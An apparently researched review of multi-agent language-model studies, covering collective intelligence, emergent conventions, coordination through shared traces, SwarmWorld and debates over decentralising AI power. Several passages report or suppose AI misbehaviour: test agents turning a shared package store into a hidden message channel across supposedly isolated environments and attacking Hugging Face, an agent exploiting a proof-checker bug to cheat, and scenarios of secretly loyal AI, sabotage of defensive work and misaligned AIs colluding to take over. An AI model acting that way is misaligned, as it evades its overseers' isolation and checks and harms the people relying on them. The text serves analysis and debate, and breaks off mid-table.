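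The factor may mostly reflect how able the members are, and accounts of Woolley's results differ on this. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) describes the factor as almost uncorrelated with members' average IQ, while Zhou and colleagues write that it is correlated with members' intelligence. Finding a factor doesn't settle the question, because one would appear even among groups whose members never spoke, as long as some groups had more able members than others.

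Zhou and colleagues looked for the same factor in 108 groups of language-model agents. The groups had three, five or eight members and used one or more of eight models, including GPT-3.5 and several sizes of Qwen2.5. In some groups every agent could read every other agent's answers, while others had one agent at the centre or random links. The agents answered questions separately, then read their neighbours' answers and revised their own. The tasks covered common sense, mathematics, games, programming and writing.

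Groups that did well on one task usually did well on the others. The average correlation between tasks was 0.55, compared with 0.28 in human groups, and a single factor accounted for 66.3% of the variation, compared with 43%. These percentages are largely another way of expressing the correlations. If five tasks all have the same correlation *r* with one another, the share that the main factor explains is roughly

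(1 + 4*r*) / 5

With *r* at 0.55, this gives 64%. The pattern was also uneven, since the correlation between writing and games was only 0.09.

The factor helps predict performance on tasks that weren't used to calculate it. Zhou and colleagues left out each of five tasks in turn, calculated the factor from the other four, and compared it with performance on the one left out. The correlation was above 0.8 for three of the tasks and about 0.5 for the other two.

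The objection about members' ability applies even more strongly to these groups than to groups of people. Zhou and colleagues scored each model individually on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the scores ranged from 80.5 to 119.9. A group of agents running a strong model would beat a group running a weak one on most tasks, even if the agents never communicated.

Zhou and colleagues found that organisation matters. The best predictor of a group's score was "skill congruence", the correlation between each agent's ability and its number of links to others. It accounted for more than half of the predictive power of their statistical model, and the members' average ability accounted for 37%. In one comparison, a group with a stronger model scored 98.8 on the collective scale and another group scored 108.4, although the first group cost 75% more to run. Groups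 with the strongest model at the centre of the network also tended to do better than groups in which every agent was linked to every other.

However, skill congruence also partly reflects ability, because it is high when the best model's answers reach the most agents. It can't distinguish between groups of identical agents, or between networks in which all agents have the same number of links. The results are good evidence that developers should put their best model where it has the most influence, but weaker evidence that a group has a general intelligence of its own.

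### How a population chooses a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) provides clearer evidence that interaction can produce something new. It uses a game about names to study conventions, which are arbitrary habits that a group shares, such as shaking hands.

A typical population has 24 agents, all running on the same model. In each interaction, the software picks two agents at random, and each chooses a name from a list of ten letters. If they choose the same letter, both gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. An agent can see the results of its last five interactions but has no information that it belongs to a population. There is no reward for agreement across the whole population.

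At first, agents rarely choose the same letter. Then several letters become popular, one becomes more common than the rest, and soon every agent uses it. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed within about 15 rounds, while Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The agreement itself is not very surprising, because simple agents that only store and delete words reach agreement in much the same way in an older mathematical model of the game. In that model every name has the same chance of winning, but the language models settled on some names more often than others.

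Ashery and colleagues looked for the source of this bias in a version of the game with only two names, Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no memory of earlier games chose M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with no preference. After one interaction, their choices were still balanced overall. They nearly always stayed with a name that had succeeded and switched after a failure.

The agents started without a preference between M and Q, but began to favour M in the third interaction. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q chose M next in 85% of cases, while one that had failed with Q and then with M chose Q in only 45%. This difference made M slightly more common, so agents succeeded with it more often and used it even more. Populations therefore tended to agree on M.

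A standard test of a single agent would miss this group bias, even though it comes from how individual agents react to different histories. Ashery and colleagues found this source by giving a single agent each possible memory and recording its choices. Safety tests could similarly check how a model behaves after various exchanges with other agents, as well as at the start of a conversation.

### How many agents can overturn a convention

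Once a population had agreed on a name, Ashery and colleagues added committed agents that always used the other one. With enough of them, the whole population switched to that name. With fewer, the population stayed mixed, because the committed agents kept using it.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. With Llama 3, one committed agent in a population of 48, or about 2%, could overturn the weaker name. With Llama 2, 67% of agents had to be committed to overturn the stronger name. Llama 3.1 populations that began with the weaker name abandoned it without any committed agents. Controlled experiments with people have put the tipping point at about 25%.

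The range depends both on the model and on which name the population has adopted, since the stronger name is harder to displace. In addition, the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five. No single percentage therefore describes how easily a minority can take over a population of agents.

All pairings were random, so any agent could meet any other. On a real network, agents may deal mostly with a few neighbours, which could make a convention easier or harder to overturn. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* notes that the 25% tipping point in people depends on a network that repeatedly exposes them to the new behaviour.

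### Coordination through traces

Agents can also influence one another without meeting or exchanging messages. Termites build nests this way, each responding to the mud that others have already placed. Biologists call this stigmergy, or coordination through traces left in a shared environment. The lock files of Carlini's compiler team work the same way, but Carlini set up that system in advance.

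In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), four agents could write to the same storage, but nobody told them that it was shared or asked them to work together. Two of them each had half of the information needed for a calculation, and the other two had tasks they could finish alone. Agents discovered this channel for themselves and coordinated through it, and an independent replication confirmed the result. The experiments covered nine models from three providers.

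In July 2026, the same thing happened outside an experiment. OpenAI was testing agents in environments meant to be isolated from one another, but the environments shared a store of software packages. Agents noticed traces of what others had fetched and turned part of the store into a message board. Any storage that several agents can write to may become such a channel, whatever its intended purpose.

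Traces can also take the place of memory. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave groups of three agents no memory from one turn to the next. The agents could send messages and write to a shared text store, but the text gradually decayed, so they had to keep reading and rewriting it to preserve anything. They developed ways of managing the store and kept up stories that evolved over time, although no agent could remember them.

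*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents create objects that others can read, change, exchange or destroy. A habit that spreads only through conversation depends on agents meeting and remembering it, while a written object can remain after they have stopped meeting or forgotten it. The paper compares this to the difference between oral and written tradition.

### SwarmWorld

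The largest of these experiments is SwarmWorld, which Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) presented in August 2026. It tests whether agents that share a world achieve more than agents that work alone, and whether they must communicate to do so.

Soha's *200 AI được đưa vào thế giới ảo, không cần giao tiếp* describes a simulation in which 200 agents start out equal on a grid of 72 by 54 squares. They find materials such as chitin and seaweed, build devices and write programs to control them. Their long-term task is to make the environment more resistant to drought, pollution and storms. The simulator determines whether a device works, so agents can't succeed just by describing a good design.

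There are four conditions:

| Condition | What agents can do |
|---|---|
| Full culture | Talk, publish notes, teach, trade and change one another's programs |
| No communication | See others' devices and copy their programs, but exchange no messages or notes |
| No explicit culture | See only physical changes, such as a new machine or a shrinking supply of material |
| Isolated search | Work alone in one of 100 separate worlds, after which the researchers take the best result on each measure |

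According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), most reuse of technology began when an agent observed an existing object, not when another agent told it about one. In one case that Soha describes, an agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent found it, copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed the new version in its own device to compare the two.

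The agents also took up different roles. Some travelled widely to look for materials and try things out, while others stayed near the devices to build and repair them. Agents changed roles as the needs of the world changed. *SwarmWorld* (Downes, 2026) quotes the paper: "No agent was assigned to be an explorer, builder, maintainer, or cultural broker". The agents had a common goal and a set of possible actions, but no assigned division of labour.

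In the final test, the researchers removed all the agents, exposed their devices to drought, pollution and storms, and scored how well the devices kept providing their services. *200 AI cùng tiến hóa, tạo “nền văn minh” khó sụp đổ*, a Vietnamese news report, gives an average score of 0.0446 for the shared world without explicit culture, about 25% higher than the 0.0356 for isolated search.

Comparing the shared world with the best of 100 isolated results sets a demanding standard, because more separate attempts give more chances of a lucky result. But the comparison may also favour the shared world, which had 200 agents while isolated search had 100. Soha reports that the isolated agents had the same opportunities to make decisions. If that means the same number per agent, the shared world had twice as many in total. How much the 0.009 gap means also depends on how much scores vary between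 runs.

Shared worlds were better than isolated search at developing a broad set of devices that could withstand different problems, but isolated search remained competitive at producing the single best device. Agents need to see what already exists to build devices that complement one another.

Envisioning reports that explicit forms of culture increased collaboration in SwarmWorld, but that their practical benefit depended on the goal and the length of time. SwarmWorld therefore doesn't show that communication is useless.

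### Are the agents just copying people?

Language models learn from human writing, much of it about conversations, companies and committees, so agents that appear to invent a society may only be repeating what they have read. The agents that spent 11 minutes appointing a fertiliser operator in Minecraft, for example, seemed to be following an exaggerated office procedure. Agents also organise themselves differently depending on the model. Tom's Hardware reports that in seven strategy games, the GPT agents behaved like a hive, while the Claude agents had a single leader and made decisions more democratically. These differences may come from the models' training, but the test was small and informal.

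Ashery and colleagues tested this explanation for their naming game. A model might favour M because of how often the letter appears in text, or it might recognise the game from a published experiment. They replaced the letters with random six-character strings for which the model had no initial preference, and tried two differently worded prompts. Populations still agreed on one name and favoured some names over others. A version of Llama 3.1 that had not been trained to follow instructions also showed the bias.

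These tests make it unlikely that the agents were repeating a known result. The wide range of tipping points is further evidence, since agents copying the human experiments should have switched at about 25%. But the tests can't rule out that training supplied the agents' individual habits, such as staying with a choice that worked, and it probably did. The group's choice would still be emergent, because no text contains the history of 24 agents reacting to one another's random strings.

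Order can also arise when agents have little to imitate. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), each agent is a single query to a model. It sees its neighbours' current states but has no memory, identity or way to send messages, and every agent gets the same question. If each agent always gives its most probable answer, the population can stop changing before it agrees. With some randomness, which the agents choose themselves, a disordered population can become ordered. The paper compares this to how particles of matter align, and to flocks of starlings, in which each bird responds to a fixed number of neighbours.

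Comparing groups that run on the same model is especially useful here, because their training is the same. Riedl's three prompts produced different coordination in the same version of GPT-4.1, so training alone can't explain the difference. The same is true of SwarmWorld's isolated and shared-world agents if they ran on the same model. Different prompts may still lead agents to imitate different things, which is a particular concern with Riedl's third prompt. He found no sign that any of the 20 characters he gave the agents affected a group's success or synergy.

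There is more reason to suspect imitation when the only evidence is that agents look sociable. *The Crowd in the Machine* (2026) describes an analysis of agents on social media, which found that most never returned to discussions they had started, few responded to those who had responded to them, and most comments had no logical connection to what they answered. The agents looked like an online community but had hardly any of the exchange that makes one useful.

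A group of agents is better tested by a task they can solve only by combining their information than by how lively their conversation is. *The Crowd in the Machine* reports on Silo-Bench, which divides the information needed for each task among the agents. In more than 1,600 runs, agents built on leading models sent many messages but often failed to turn them into a correct joint answer. They did worse as tasks required more coordination, and groups of 50 or more agents never succeeded on the hardest tasks.

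## Could general intelligence arise from many systems together?

Some researchers expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task people routinely do, will first appear as a network of systems rather than a single model. Human history gives some support for this, since organised groups have achieved far more than individuals. But no experiment has yet shown that a group of AI systems can have general abilities that its best member lacks.

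### Minsky and Drexler

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the idea its best-known form in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He described the mind as a large number of small processes, none of them intelligent, whose interactions produce intelligence. He called these processes agents, but each did far less than a language model with tools. When a child stacks blocks, for example, one process might find a block and another grasp it.

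In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed that advanced AI would come as a collection of services. According to the summary in *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), he argued that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a limited task, than from one all-purpose agent.

The usual objection is that integrated agents would outcompete services. An agent that handles a whole project loses no information in handovers, whereas each service has only what the previous one passed on. Tran and Kiela's argument that messages can't add information about the answer supports this objection. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites a similar proof that, without new outside information, a network of agents that delegate decisions can't beat an ideal decision maker with all the network's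 information.

However, the paper also cites a proof that a team's relative advantage grows as tasks involve more steps and more parallel parts. Both results can hold because real AI models aren't ideal decision makers. In the paper's own model, an agent's chance of failing at a step depends on how much text it must process and how much thinking it can do. Splitting up a task may therefore prevent more errors than the handovers between agents cause.

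Sajjadi Mohammadabadi adds that the case for a single agent weakens when a task requires separate contexts, tools that run in parallel or isolated environments for running code. Drexler's services could easily require separate contexts. For example, if a hospital and an insurer each keep their records private, no single agent can have all the information.

### Three current versions

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay published in *Science*, that intelligence has always grown through social organisation. They describe earlier "intelligence explosions" that came from new kinds of groups rather than better brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of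 their members. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding the whole system's role in the economy. Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents.

This history shows how much organisation can add, but it doesn't show that individual ability matters little. Chimpanzees also live in groups, but no way of organising them has produced writing. Evans and colleagues point out that language models learn from the accumulated writing of human society. A model is therefore partly a social product, but a single model can also have many of the benefits of society without belonging to a group.

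*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, one of which is large collectives of AGI agents. The others are scaling up current methods, inventing new kinds of AI, and AI that improves itself, and several could happen at once. The paper defines AGI as AI at about the level of the median person, and superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. For example, if tens of thousands of experts worked together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, a superintelligence would do better in perhaps a tenth of the time.

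Combining many systems matters most as a route to general intelligence if individual models stop improving at about human level. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four each year. After six years, the same budget would pay for 4⁶, or about 4,000, times as many copies. If λ, the "stepping on toes" parameter, were 0.6, these copies would together work about 150 times as fast as one. It is less certain whether they could also solve harder problems, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether groups could do most research and development or only a narrow range of tasks.

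Tomašev and colleagues start from agents below human level. In their "patchwork AGI", agents with complementary skills pass each task to whichever agent does it best. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures and a third analyses trends, while an orchestrator combines the results. They also argue that economics favours such networks, because the most powerful models cost too much for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software that chooses between them. General ability could build up slowly, or appear suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator.

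The financial example is weaker evidence than it may seem. Each agent needs the others partly because it has only some of the tools. In the financial-analysis tests described earlier, teamwork improved an ability that a single agent already had.

The hypothesis also assumes that individual models have large gaps in their abilities. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), the evaluation organisation METR estimated that the tasks an early version of Claude Mythos Preview completes half the time would take a person 16 hours or more. As individual models improve, a network has fewer gaps to fill.

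### Several voices in one chain of thought

A single model may also get some of the benefits of a group by simulating one. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models often write their chains of thought like a conversation, in which one voice suggests an approach and another objects. Evans and Agüera y Arcas co-wrote the paper, and their essay relies heavily on it.

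The researchers compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models on 8,262 problems. They used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to count conversational behaviours in the chains of thought. After allowing for length, questions followed by answers were 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in that of DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model of the same size. Shifts of perspective were 21 points more common. In one chemistry problem, Gemini identified five voices in R1's reasoning, including a sceptical one that rechecked assumptions.

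The number of voices depends on Gemini's interpretation. Kim, Lai and colleagues tested Gemini on transcripts of human debates without speaker labels, and its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the true numbers. But every debate had at least two speakers, so this test can't show how often Gemini would find several voices in a transcript of one person thinking aloud.

The comparison also can't show that the voices improve the answers, because reasoning models differ from ordinary ones in other ways. To test for a causal effect, Kim, Lai and colleagues intervened in a much smaller model derived from R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler "features", and chose a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They tested the model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach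 a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while reversing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. With the feature strengthened, the model also wrote more questions and disagreements and checked its results more often.

This shows that the surprise feature affects accuracy, but the voices may not be the reason. Strengthening randomly chosen conversational features raised accuracy only about 4 points more than doing the same with features unrelated to conversation. If conversation itself were responsible, the difference would probably be larger.

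Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, give another reason for caution. They studied features that are more active in reasoning than in other text. In each of their 22 setups, between 45% and 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few words associated with them into text that contained no reasoning. Such a feature may respond to a word like "wait" rather than to the reasoning that usually follows it.

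Kim, Lai and colleagues chose their feature differently, so these percentages don't apply directly to it. But if strengthening a feature makes a model write "wait" more often, the word could prompt the model to check its work without any society of voices. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025) interprets similar features as signs of uncertainty, reflection and exploration, all of which can occur in a single thinker.

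The training experiments are better evidence that dialogue helps. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters practised Countdown and was rewarded only for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and questions and disagreements became more common in its reasoning although it was not rewarded for them. In another experiment, models first studied solutions to the same problems, written either as conversations or as monologues. After 40 steps of further training, the model that had studied conversations reached about 38%, compared with 28% for the one that had studied monologues. With a different small model, the gap after 150 steps was wider, at 40% compared with 18%. However, a Qwen model that had studied neither eventually caught up.

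Evans and colleagues write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of leading reasoning models on hard problems. Their interventions don't establish this, because they used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. For the large models, the evidence is a statistical analysis of behaviours that accompanied correct answers.

Kim, Lai and colleagues don't take sides on whether a reasoning model is one mind or a simulated group. Either way, the model counts as one agent because all its voices share one history. The voices don't have to summarise their findings for one another, so they lose no information in messages, but they also have no separate evidence to contribute. The results therefore support the idea that good reasoning resembles a discussion, but weaken the case for using several systems to hold that discussion.

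In an experiment by Bertalanič and Fortuna, a model that reasoned better also had less to gain from working in a team. A small reasoning model was right 87% of the time on its own, compared with 56% for an ordinary model of similar size. But after five copies of the reasoning model debated, their answers were equivalent to those of only 1.02 independent agents, compared with 1.12 for the ordinary model.

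### Firms, markets and science

The comparison with human institutions works best for accumulated records. Scientists start from what earlier scientists wrote down, and agents can do the same with code, proofs and notes. Agents can pass on knowledge even more effectively, since a new copy can take over another agent's whole memory, while a student has to learn from a teacher. Genewein and colleagues add that developers can use one generation's work to train the next.

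But the records must be sound. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes how debating models may keep the right conclusion because they memorised it in training, while basing their stated reasons less on the evidence and more on the group's responses. A scientist who built on those reasons could go wrong even though the conclusion was correct.

**Specialisation** carries over less well from firms to AI collectives. People in a firm know different things because learning a profession takes years. Genewein and colleagues call specialisation in today's AI collectives "often superficial", because the specialists are usually general models with different instructions. They think the gains from using several agents often come from working in parallel. Agents can differ more substantially if they have different tools, private data or training.

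Models can be copied, which also changes the economics of dividing work among them. A law firm with one outstanding lawyer gives some cases to others because her time is limited. If the firm could copy her, it would need the others only where they were cheaper. The case for patchwork AGI therefore depends heavily on what models cost to run. Tomašev and colleagues expect specialised models to remain slightly cheaper even if the most powerful ones become much less expensive.

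A group of agents can also grow faster than any firm. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it now takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at their historical rate. They think a developer could increase the number of artificial researchers 18-fold within hours or weeks.

AI researchers that are copies of the same model would share many of their mistakes. Markets and science benefit from participants who know different things, and a second copy of a model is less likely to catch the first one's errors than a second laboratory is. *The Reasoning Trap* argues that copies can't produce new external evidence by combining their answers. They can still get such evidence by running experiments or consulting sources. Too much discussion may also narrow the range of ideas that agents explore. *When Models Choose the Question* (2026) cites research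 that links dense communication among agents to settling on scientific ideas too early.

AI groups also lack many of the institutions that human groups rely on. Evans and colleagues point out that a court can function whoever its members are, because judge, attorney and jury are well-defined roles. They want equivalent institutions for AI agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose controlled markets with rules for the agents.

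Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment that shows why such institutions matter. A group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick quickly spread. Some agents denounced the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually organised a boycott, but they had no way to punish the cheats, such as a scientific journal's power to reject or retract fraudulent papers.

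### Telling a collective from a strong model

Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general intelligence. A group could pass this test too easily if its members have different tools. A fairer test would compare the group with its strongest member on an equal budget, giving that member all the group's data and tools and enough time to use them. It would also include separate copies of that member that don't communicate, because a group may win just by making more attempts.

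*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* gives a condition for when separate attempts beat one long attempt. As a single agent thinks for longer, its error rate falls until it reaches a floor, ε∞. Suppose each separate attempt fails with probability ε, and all attempts have the same outcome in a share ρ of cases. With a large enough budget, separate attempts do better if

ρε < ε∞

If ε is 20% and ρ is 0.5, the error rate of separate attempts can't fall below 10%. They would eventually beat a single agent whose error rate levels off at 12%, but not one whose error rate levels off at 8%. A communicating group would have to beat both the single agent and the separate attempts to show that interaction helps.

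If general intelligence can arise from a group of systems, the group should outperform a single agent on many kinds of task, and better organisation should widen its lead even when the underlying model stays the same. If the group's success comes mainly from a strong model, the lead should disappear once a single agent has the same resources. OpenAI's Noam Brown gave the model most of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof, but he had no single-agent run for comparison. The best evidence that general intelligence can arise collectively is the one task in the Microsoft and Berkeley experiments that only a team finished. Establishing this would require similar results across most kinds of mental work, with teams and single agents given equal budgets.

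## Would decentralised AI prevent a concentration of power?

Spreading control of AI would remove some of the easiest ways for a small group to dominate everyone else, but it would also give more people access to dangerous capabilities. It couldn't prevent a concentration of power by itself, because a few developers would probably still build the most capable models. The effect depends on who controls the models, because a company that owns a swarm of agents is no less powerful when the swarm has no leader.

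The argument for spreading control has four steps:

1. Advanced AI will give whoever controls it great economic, political and military power.
2. Only a few companies and governments can build it.
3. The boards, laws and rivals that should restrain them may fail.
4. Many parties should therefore share control of AI.

### Power depends on the size of the lead

Computer scientist Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) compares AI with railways, oil and electricity, which changed who could take part in the economy and who accumulated power. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) stresses political power. If people read and write nearly everything through one secret model, its owner can shape what they believe and censor whatever it wants. Military power could come from better weapons and hacking, or from machines that replace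 soldiers.

How much power this gives the leader depends on how far ahead it is. If a rival's model is nearly as good, customers and governments can use that one instead. If AI doubles in ability every six months, a leader that is six months ahead stays twice as able as its rival. But if AI speeds up its own development, so that the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the same leader completes three doublings in ten and a half months, before the rival has completed one.

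Davidson and Hadshar, researchers at Forethought, worry that automated AI research could give one developer a lead large enough for world domination. They think governments could prevent this, for example by making that developer sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The developer might also have to sell competitors the parameters of models trained with a tenth as much computation.

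### Few builders, many followers

Konwinski puts the full cost of training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in the billions of dollars. He adds that the largest computer clusters and many of the best researchers are in a few closed laboratories, while universities can hardly access the systems their research made possible. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the 1970s, when computers became smaller and more widely distributed, with the present, when AI systems are moving into ever larger data centres.

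High development costs limit the number of AI developers, but not necessarily to one. Davidson and Hadshar point out that if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of developing it, two projects can split the market and both make a profit. For example, if revenue is $500 billion and each project costs $200 billion, two projects can be profitable but three cannot.

AI abilities also spread after the frontier has moved on. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, estimates that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. One party would need the newest models to dominate, but a terrorist needs only a model that is good enough. Older models can therefore be misused even if one party controls the frontier, and their spread doesn't stop that party from dominating.

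### How checks could fail

OpenAI's board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. Buterin called the company's structure an "abject failure" because five people had made key decisions on secret information and refused to explain them until employees threatened to quit (quoted in Fortune, 2023). The board was meant to check power, but it had concentrated power in its own members. It lost because OpenAI depended on staff who could refuse to cooperate. Employees will lose that leverage if AI agents do most of the work.

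Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar also examined in 2025 how a small group could use AI to seize power over a whole country. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and it fails if enough of them refuse. Leaders who could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to themselves would no longer need their support. A developer could also make its systems secretly loyal to itself before a government or army starts to use them, or a few people could keep the most powerful AI capabilities to themselves.

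Anyone who seized power this way would have to trust the AI and could hardly use other people to check it. The attempt might therefore create an opportunity for misaligned AI, which has goals its makers didn't intend.

This is a reason to want restraints that don't depend on the goodwill of the people they restrain, such as rivals with comparable AI, though it doesn't establish that courts, elections and competition law would fail. It is less clear what should be decentralised. Some advocates want everyone to have the models' parameters, while others want more developers or more say for the people who use AI.

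### Howard's case against restricting development

Howard was responding to 2023 proposals to set safety standards for developing general-purpose models and perhaps to license developers. He argued that nobody can guarantee the safety of a general-purpose tool, whether it is a model, a computer or a pen. In his view, regulators who insisted on a guarantee would have to deny people access to the model itself and let them use only a restricted service.

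If rules restricted access to AI models, insiders would still have the full model. Thieves would have it too, because a model is a set of numbers that anyone can copy, and organisations with about $100 million to spend could train their own. Ambitious people would try to join the companies that had the models or the agencies that licensed them. Howard thought a licensing board could become the most powerful group in the world. Enforcing the rules would also mean monitoring personal computers, since people might pool them to train a model.

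He wanted governments to regulate uses instead. Anyone who harmed others with AI would be liable, and anyone who connected AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it and sometimes pass an audit. With open models, many more experts could look for threats and prepare defences.

Howard's point about unequal access still holds, but he also claimed that developing a model can't be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. That claim is harder to defend after July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Testing is a kind of use, but it happens within the company developing the model, where rules about products may not apply. The incident is also evidence against the idea that AI is safe as long as only a few companies have it.

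### Defensive acceleration

Buterin, who created the blockchain Ethereum, agrees with much of Howard's diagnosis but thinks open access is not enough. He calls his programme d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves more than they help attackers, and that don't require a central authority. Examples include technology for improving indoor air, open-source vaccines and software that a computer can prove free of certain faults.

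Buterin argues that defence supports democracy because free societies do best when defence is easy. When attack is easy, people fight until the strongest rules, or they accept a protector who never gives up power. He therefore criticises supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. Their approach may prevent a dictatorship by the group they fear most, but it does not address catastrophe, a self-appointed protector or AI that disempowers everyone.

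He accepts some central control. If liability rules proved too weak, he would favour a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. Industrial AI chips would need new signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all chips or none, so no country could exempt its own army. The three bodies would have a great deal of power over AI, but they could use it only to stop everyone at once. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), a conversation published in May, discusses the related idea of "sanctuary technology", which provides safety and coordination without taking away people's freedom.

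### The case against spreading control

**More people could misuse AI.** Konwinski accepts that more capable systems could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. If each of *n* parties with full access has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and they act independently, the probability that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 0.1%, this is about 1% for ten parties and 63% for a thousand. The numbers are invented, but they show how a small risk per party can become a large one for everybody. The people harmed may also have had no say in who got access.

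**Developers can't recall an open-weight model that turns out to be harmful.** A company that finds a dangerous ability in its online service can block it or withdraw the model. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to get past the developer's restrictions, which Buterin describes as a speed bump.

A developer that takes time to make its AI safe may lose the race to a competitor that doesn't. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) expects a company to lose more than three months to the extra work of aligning an AI, which means making it reliably pursue the intended goals. Competition could therefore favour the least careful developers when care matters most.

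**Several AIs don't necessarily restrain one another.** In the same discussion, Finnveden argues that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, may cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another participant suggests that one of them might instead side with humans in return for a larger share, but people could not enforce such a deal. Adding companies may not help, since they all train their models with similar methods and data. The earlier findings on shared errors make this more plausible, although agreeing on wrong answers is very different from plotting together.

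### Where does defence keep up?

Spreading AI also spreads the means of defence. In the example above, defences that stopped 99% of attempts would bring the risk from a thousand parties back down to about 1%, the same as for ten parties with no defences. Whether defences could realistically be that effective depends on the kind of attack.

Buterin (2025) discusses three kinds in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario published by Kokotajlo and others in April 2025. In one of its endings, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with biological weapons.

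Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut the transmission of a disease by a factor of four, immediate warnings to infected people by three, and modest improvements to the immune system by 1.5, for a combined 18-fold reduction. A patient who would otherwise infect 15 others would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. But the factors are rough guesses, and somebody has to install the equipment in the world's buildings before an attack. Buterin concedes that these measures wouldn't protect against tiny killer drones or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

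Defenders have better prospects in software. A developer with an AI that finds faults can run it before releasing a program, so an attacker with the same AI finds little. This requires the defender's AI to be about as good as the attacker's, which supports wide access. Buterin expects defence to win in the long run, but he admits that many security experts are less optimistic. He expects that an AI available only to the attacker would find many faults in the short term, and old systems may remain in use for years.

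Buterin wants people to defend against persuasion with a locally run AI that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. If not everyone can get one in time, he thinks politicians and officials should have theirs first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of extreme caution about AI, replies that defences are seldom ready before they are needed. He asks why nobody had built an AI that could talk people out of AI-induced psychosis in time.

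Buterin thinks imperfect defences could deter even a powerful AI from attacking, if they gave the attack a high chance of partly failing. But his argument depends on the defenders' AI being on their side and not far behind the attacker's. He writes that if the strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put filters and sensors in buildings.

Kokotajlo answers that by then there may be no independent second AI, because companies will have merged or the leader will have driven out its rivals. He adds that a six-month gap might be too large. Davidson disagrees, since building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. To catch an AI that sabotages defensive work, he suggests asking human experts for their own list of promising ideas and checking whether the AI has left out the best ones. Kokotajlo doubts that people within a company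 would agree on what such an omission meant.

The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests. Kokotajlo agrees that hostility to open models is becoming riskier and that building a single dominant AI isn't the only way forward. He wants countries to regulate AGI jointly because he believes attack generally beats defence with AI. Buterin doesn't think openness alone justifies speeding up frontier AI.

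### One Western project or several?

Davidson and Hadshar compare plans to merge the West's AGI projects, or shut down all but the leading one, with leaving several in place. They treat "Western" as nearly the same as American, and assume that merging would require heavy involvement by the US government.

| | Likely effect of having one project | Why the effect is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
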